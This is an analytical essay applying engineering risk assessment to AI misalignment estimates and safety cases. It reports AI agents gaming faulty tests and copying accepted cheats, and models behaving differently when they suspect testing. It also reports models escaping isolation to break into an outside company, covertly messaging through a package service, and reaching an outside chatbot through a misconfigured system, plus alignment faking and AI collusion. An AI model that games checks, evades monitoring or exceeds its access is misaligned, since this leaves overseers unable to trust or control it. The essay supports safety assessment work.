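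Testing is still useful when a model sometimes suspects a test, but fewer runs can reveal an attack. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 95 percent of 300 runs. Only the other 15 runs can reveal an attack. If the model has a 60 percent chance of attacking in each of those runs, at least one attack is almost certain. If the chance is only 1 percent, there is an 86 percent chance of seeing no attacks, compared with 5 percent if it had suspected no test in any of the 300 runs. If it suspects a test every time, the lack of attacks is no evidence of how it behaves in real use, just as tests that never include a bug's triggering condition can't reveal the bug.

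Nobody knows how many runs count in practice. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned alignment testing, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2 percent of runs. The later question may have suggested the answer, or the model's written reasoning during the runs may have omitted the idea.

Artificial conditions can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. But a model can also mistake real people for fabricated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July.

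Ordinary design errors also pass unrealistic tests, as the injection system in Taylor's 1971 report did at low steam flow. Once the staff noticed the pattern, they could test at full flow, and the sensor would not change in response. But the MIRI essay points out that training a model to pass a test for deception may instead make it better at passing while still being deceptive, so the attempt to correct a visible failure would hide it.

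### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some misbehavior depends on what a model encounters after release. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, and they could report the fault instead. Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 94 percent cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when they saw only honest work.

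Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against their spread. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating didn't always last. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

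Vaid used released models with fixed weights, so the change came entirely from what the agents saw. Training could still be the source of the fault, because it could have left a tendency to copy accepted cheats that appears only when an agent sees one. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which a teammate's cheat had succeeded, so it apparently lacked this tendency.

Unusually, an agent that cheats creates the condition that leads the next one to cheat. In Taylor's example, high steam flow set off the sensor fault, but the fault didn't raise the steam flow at other plants. If 16 agents each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, the average team would have about one cheater, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 3 million. But the chance of at least one would be 69 percent. If an automated check accepts that first cheat and the team can see it, most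 of the other agents will probably copy it in the next round.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments, in which agents were writing computer-checked proofs of mathematical statements. One agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in its statement. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

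Exposure is probably only part of the cause, however. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up forbidden methods from a shared message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its messages may have encouraged an existing tendency.

### Three kinds of fault in one model

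Treating misalignment as a design error fits the tendencies that an AI model shows in run after run, such as Mythos 5's readiness to treat a real person as part of an exercise. Every copy has the same tendency, so a second copy is a poor check on the first, and one confirmed case is a reason to retrain the model everywhere. An assessor can reason about such a tendency much as an engineer reasons about a pipe with a design error, although the fault is harder to find because an AI model has no design drawing to check.

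A failure rate can describe how a model's behavior varies between runs on one kind of task. Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate in the same sense as a pump's rate of failing to start, and it predicts later runs if they resemble those 43. But every copy of the model has the same unknown rate, whereas pumps of one type differ a little. If the estimate is too low, it is too low for every copy. Kaplan's distribution over possible frequencies therefore suits this case better than a single probability.

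Two parts of misalignment fit neither model. One is behavior that changes when an AI suspects it is being tested, because an assessor can't assume that the rate measured in testing applies in deployment. The other is misbehavior that spreads between agents. A fault tree can multiply the credence that a fault exists by the chance of its trigger only if the trigger arises independently of the fault, which may not be true when agents read each other's work.

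## What the engineering record implies for AI risk estimates and safety cases

AI developers already publish assessments of misalignment, and some researchers have begun to adapt PRA to AI. The experience of reactor, structural and software engineers suggests five ways to improve this work, though there is a serious objection to each.

Suppose a company wants an AI model to handle a million office tasks. The model misbehaved 10 times in a million test tasks, for example by claiming to have checked a figure when it hadn't, so its measured misbehavior rate is 1 in 100,000. The company's safety team also thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a harmful disposition, which would lead it to send confidential data to an outside server whenever it saw a chance to do so unnoticed. The team expects about 1 real task in 1,000 to offer such a chance, and thinks that none of the tests did.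 An executive reads a one-page report from the team before deciding whether to release the model.

### Say whether the number includes misalignment

If the team reports only the measured rate, the executive will expect about 10 minor incidents. As with the narrow pipe, leaving out the doubt amounts to giving the disposition a probability of zero. Including the doubt adds 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 expected data leaks, which triples the expected number of incidents.

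The simplest remedy is to state what the estimate leaves out, as structural codes do when they note that the calculated probability of failure excludes human error. The safety team could add that the measured rate of misbehavior doesn't cover tendencies the tests could not trigger.

Anthropic had to make a clarification of this kind three days after it published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Mythos Preview. It amended two sections to explain that the risks under discussion came from failure modes like those it had found in that model, and were not all future alignment risks. Someone who read only the first version could have thought that the conclusions covered more risks.

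A PRA can also include misalignment in the calculation. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for applying PRA to general-purpose models. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, specialist knowledge and access to tools, and ask how each could lead to harm. They start there rather than from a list of parts because nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates.

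The assessors write each path to harm as a chain of steps and combine the steps' probabilities. In a simplified example, they multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance of harm if someone misuses it. They then place the result in a broad band. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion.

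Wisakanto and colleagues list strategic deception among the hazards, so misalignment is within their method's scope. But the three steps in the example don't include the chance that the model has a harmful disposition. An assessor could add that as a step and enter the 2 percent there. An assessor who entered a measured rate of deception instead would be assuming that the tests had triggered the disposition. The method requires assessors to write down their assumptions, so a reviewer could notice the substitution.

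Safety cases raise a similar problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a developer may choose a narrower context than the one in which people will use the model, and so exclude some risks by definition.

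The main objection to stating what an estimate leaves out is that nobody can list everything, and readers soon learn to skip a standard disclaimer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook has the same problem with causes that nobody has thought of. But the safety team has thought of this disposition and estimated how likely it is. Readers are less likely to skip "The rate excludes a 2 percent chance of about 1,000 data leaks" than a general warning about unknown risks.

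### Report the credence and the measured rate separately, or combine them

The team could give the executive two figures or multiply them into one. With 10 ordinary incidents and 20 leaks expected in a million tasks, the combined rate is 30 per million. A different model could have the same combined rate without any suspected disposition.

| | The company's model | A rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured misbehavior rate | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
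| Credence in the harmful disposition | 2% | Negligible |
| Expected incidents in a million tasks | 30 | 30 |
| Most likely outcome | About 10 minor incidents | About 30 minor incidents |
| Worst outcome considered | 2% chance of about 1,000 leaks | Somewhat more than 30 minor incidents |

The company could train away the rival model's common mistakes or accept them, but it should look for the disposition in its own model, for example with tests that offer a convincing chance to leak data.

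Separate figures also show which part of the estimate is weak. The expected total would be 15 incidents if the team's credence were 0.5 percent and 90 if it were 8 percent, but the measured part would stay at 10. Ditlevsen argued for two numbers for similar reasons.

The objection to reporting two separate figures is that the executive still has to make one decision. Someone who sees a familiar measured rate beside an unfamiliar credence may ignore the credence, and no one can rank models on two figures without combining them. So the team should probably give the combined rate as well, as long as it shows the parts and how far the total depends on the credence. The combined rate also needs to separate leaks from minor incidents, because adding them together counts a false claim about a spreadsheet the same as a theft.

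Developers often use words instead. Anthropic (2026) called the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 "low" in the executive summary of their system card, a technical safety report, and later corrected this to "very low" to match another section. A reader can't tell from these phrases how much the two levels of risk differ, or whether the risk is very low because misalignment is unlikely or because it would do little harm.

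The method of Wisakanto and colleagues is better in this respect, because assessors rate the severity and likelihood of each scenario separately. However, the report card shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios in each group. If ten independent scenarios of equal severity each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one will happen is 18 percent, yet the group gets the same rating as one of those scenarios alone. Wisakanto and colleagues take the highest level so that averaging doesn't dilute the worst risks, but an ordinary PRA also avoids dilution, by adding the scenarios up.

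### Assume the model is misaligned and work out the harm

Risk achievement worth lets reactor analysts judge how serious a hidden fault would be before they estimate how likely it is. The safety team can do the same. If the model has the disposition, it will leak data about 1,000 times in a million tasks, and its total rate of misbehavior will be 101 times the measured rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the 2 percent credence, so the executive can use it even if the credence seems like guesswork.

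The calculation also helps in choosing safeguards. A monitoring system that blocks 90 percent of leaks would still let about 100 through. A network rule that allows the model to contact only approved servers could stop nearly all the leaks, although it would do little about the 10 minor incidents. A team that looked only at the measured rate would have had no reason to propose the rule.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends monitoring and access control partly because they can limit the harm even if a model is misaligned. Working from safety engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly prefer to guard an AI component with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly, because nobody understands the component well enough to certify it.

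Separating harm from likelihood also explains how a model can be both better aligned and riskier. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* notes that in the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the "best-aligned" model it had released, but also rated its overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Both can be true if the model is less likely to misbehave but could do more damage when it does. For example, if the chance of misbehavior halves and the damage grows tenfold, the risk rises fivefold.

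Deciding what to assume is difficult. A reactor analyst knows that a failed pump delivers no water, but a misaligned model might leak data, sabotage code or do nothing unusual for months. For a very capable model, the worst outcome an assessor can imagine may always be unacceptable, in which case the calculation would give the same result for a sensible release and a reckless one. The calculation works best when it assumes a specific disposition, such as the one in the example, but it then covers only that disposition.

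The safeguards may also fail. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the models went through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also used this service as a message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. An analyst who had assumed the models were misaligned, but trusted the isolation, would have predicted almost no harm outside the company.

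OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain a highly capable model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

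On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review the case three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens only the last stage, because someone still has to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

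### Judge how the developer made the model as well as how it tested

Certifiers of aircraft software examine how developers worked because tests can't find the rarest faults. The safety team has the same reason to examine how its model was trained. Its million tests gave the model no convincing chance to leak data, so they can't change the team's 2 percent credence that the model has the disposition, but evidence about training could. Suppose auditors discover that some training tasks rewarded the model for hiding what it had done, and judge this discovery five times as likely if the model has the disposition as if it doesn't. The team's credence should then rise from 2 percent to about 9 percent, and the expected number of leaks from 20 to 93, although the measured rate would still be 1 in 100,000.

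Anthropic's reports already include such evidence. The argument about sabotage in its February *Risk Report* (2026) starts with what to expect before testing, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers have found it to produce a coherently misaligned model on purpose. It then turns to the alignment tests. The April update on Mythos Preview adds Anthropic's checks of its training environments and data, and discusses the risk of "Goodharting", in which training improves a model's score on a measure without improving what the measure is supposed to track.

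OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task.) Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

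The objection to process evidence is stronger for AI than for aircraft software, where researchers already complain that nobody has measured how well a given level of rigor predicts faults. Experience with earlier models may be a poor guide to the next one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic trained both. Outsiders also depend on the developer to describe its process accurately. In one of its April corrections, Anthropic said its staff had tested only one key component of the training monitor against deliberate attacks, rather than the whole system.

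The number of alignment techniques a developer has used can also be misleading. Suppose the safety team got its 2 percent by judging that each of three training techniques had a 27 percent chance of failing to remove the disposition, and multiplying: 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 ≈ 0.02. Multiplying is correct only if the techniques fail independently. If all three fail under the same conditions, the team's credence that the disposition remains should be 27 percent, and the expected number of leaks should be 270.

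Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this worry applies to real techniques. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three that fit easily into current training are learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings based on written principles, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By Dung and Mai's analysis, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

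- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

Techniques based on AI ratings or weaker AI supervisors have a further weakness, because the AI systems involved might collude.

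Dung and Mai illustrate the effect of correlated failures with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion, and if they are perfectly correlated, 1 time in 10. If a single condition with a 1 percent chance defeats all ten techniques, the chance of joint failure is at least 1 in 100, which is 100 million times the independent figure. Reactor assessments use the beta factor to avoid the same mistake of assuming that redundant pumps fail independently.

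Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two techniques with different weaknesses. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ideally, if one lies, the other tells the judge. The other technique is representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. In theory, dangerous generalization is the only condition that would make both fail. But nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on arguments about how the techniques work rather than on measured failures, and it leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that act on a model after training. It is more useful for identifying which techniques shouldn't be counted as independent safeguards than for estimating how likely any of them is to fail.

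### Keep the checks that catch what the number omits

Lochbaum's dispute with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was about using calculated risk to justify fewer tests and inspections. The company in the example could face the same choice. Suppose it monitors every task and the monitor catches 90 percent of misbehavior. Because the measured rate of misbehavior is so low, a manager proposes saving money by monitoring only one task in ten.

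| | Monitor every task | Monitor one task in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents missed in a million tasks | 1 | 9 |
| Leaks missed in a million tasks, if the disposition is present | 100 | 910 |
| Credence in the disposition after 10,000 tasks in which the monitor catches no leak | About 2.5 in a million | 0.8% |

At the measured rate, the cheaper scheme would result in eight more minor incidents, which the executive might well accept. Its main drawback is in the last two rows. If the disposition is present, full monitoring would almost certainly reveal it within the first 10,000 tasks, and the company could withdraw the model before most of the leaks happened. The cheaper scheme would have a 41 percent chance of catching nothing in that time. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it knows about the monitor. If it hid better under observation, both schemes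 would be less informative.

OpenAI faces a version of this decision whenever it moves a model from research to use by its own staff, because the model then leaves its isolated environment and gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the move, the company requires tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work inside the company. OpenAI therefore relaxes isolation partly because of test results, but it continues to monitor everything the model does in internal use, which could catch problems the tests missed.

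The best objection is Commissioner McGaffigan's point in 1999 that a risk estimate can also show where more checking is needed. A company that refuses to relax any check will spend as much on harmless tasks as on dangerous ones. It will also learn little about how a model behaves in real use, because the model will never leave isolation. The rule therefore has to be narrower, so that the company can relax a check when the estimate measures what the check is meant to catch. If repeated tests show that the model's arithmetic is reliable, people can stop rechecking its sums. The measured rate doesn't justify cutting the monitoring for data leaks, because the tests never gave the model a convincing chance to leak data.

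### Where reactor and building practice gives no guidance

Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant's pipes with its design calculations, and the law requires the plant's owner to let them in. The nearest equivalent in AI is a pilot program that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the outside groups that will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The program's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

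More access would help outsiders check how a model was trained and whether the monitoring works as described. But they would still have no design calculation to compare the model with, because none exists. Even a regulator with full legal powers would have this problem, and nuclear practice offers no method for inspecting a design that its own designers can't read.

Reactor regulators also have numerical limits to compare an estimate with, such as the largest increase in core damage frequency that counts as small. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI companies' safety policies lack such numerical thresholds. The executive who learns that the combined rate is 3 in 100,000 has no agreed standard for judging whether that is acceptable, or how many minor incidents are as serious as one leak.

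Another difference is that AI developers replace their models within months, while an American reactor runs for decades on much the same design. An error that inspectors find in a reactor after 20 years can therefore still be worth correcting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's report doesn't cover Opus 5, which came out after that date. By the time a model has a long enough record to settle doubts about its disposition, the company may already have replaced it with one that has no record.
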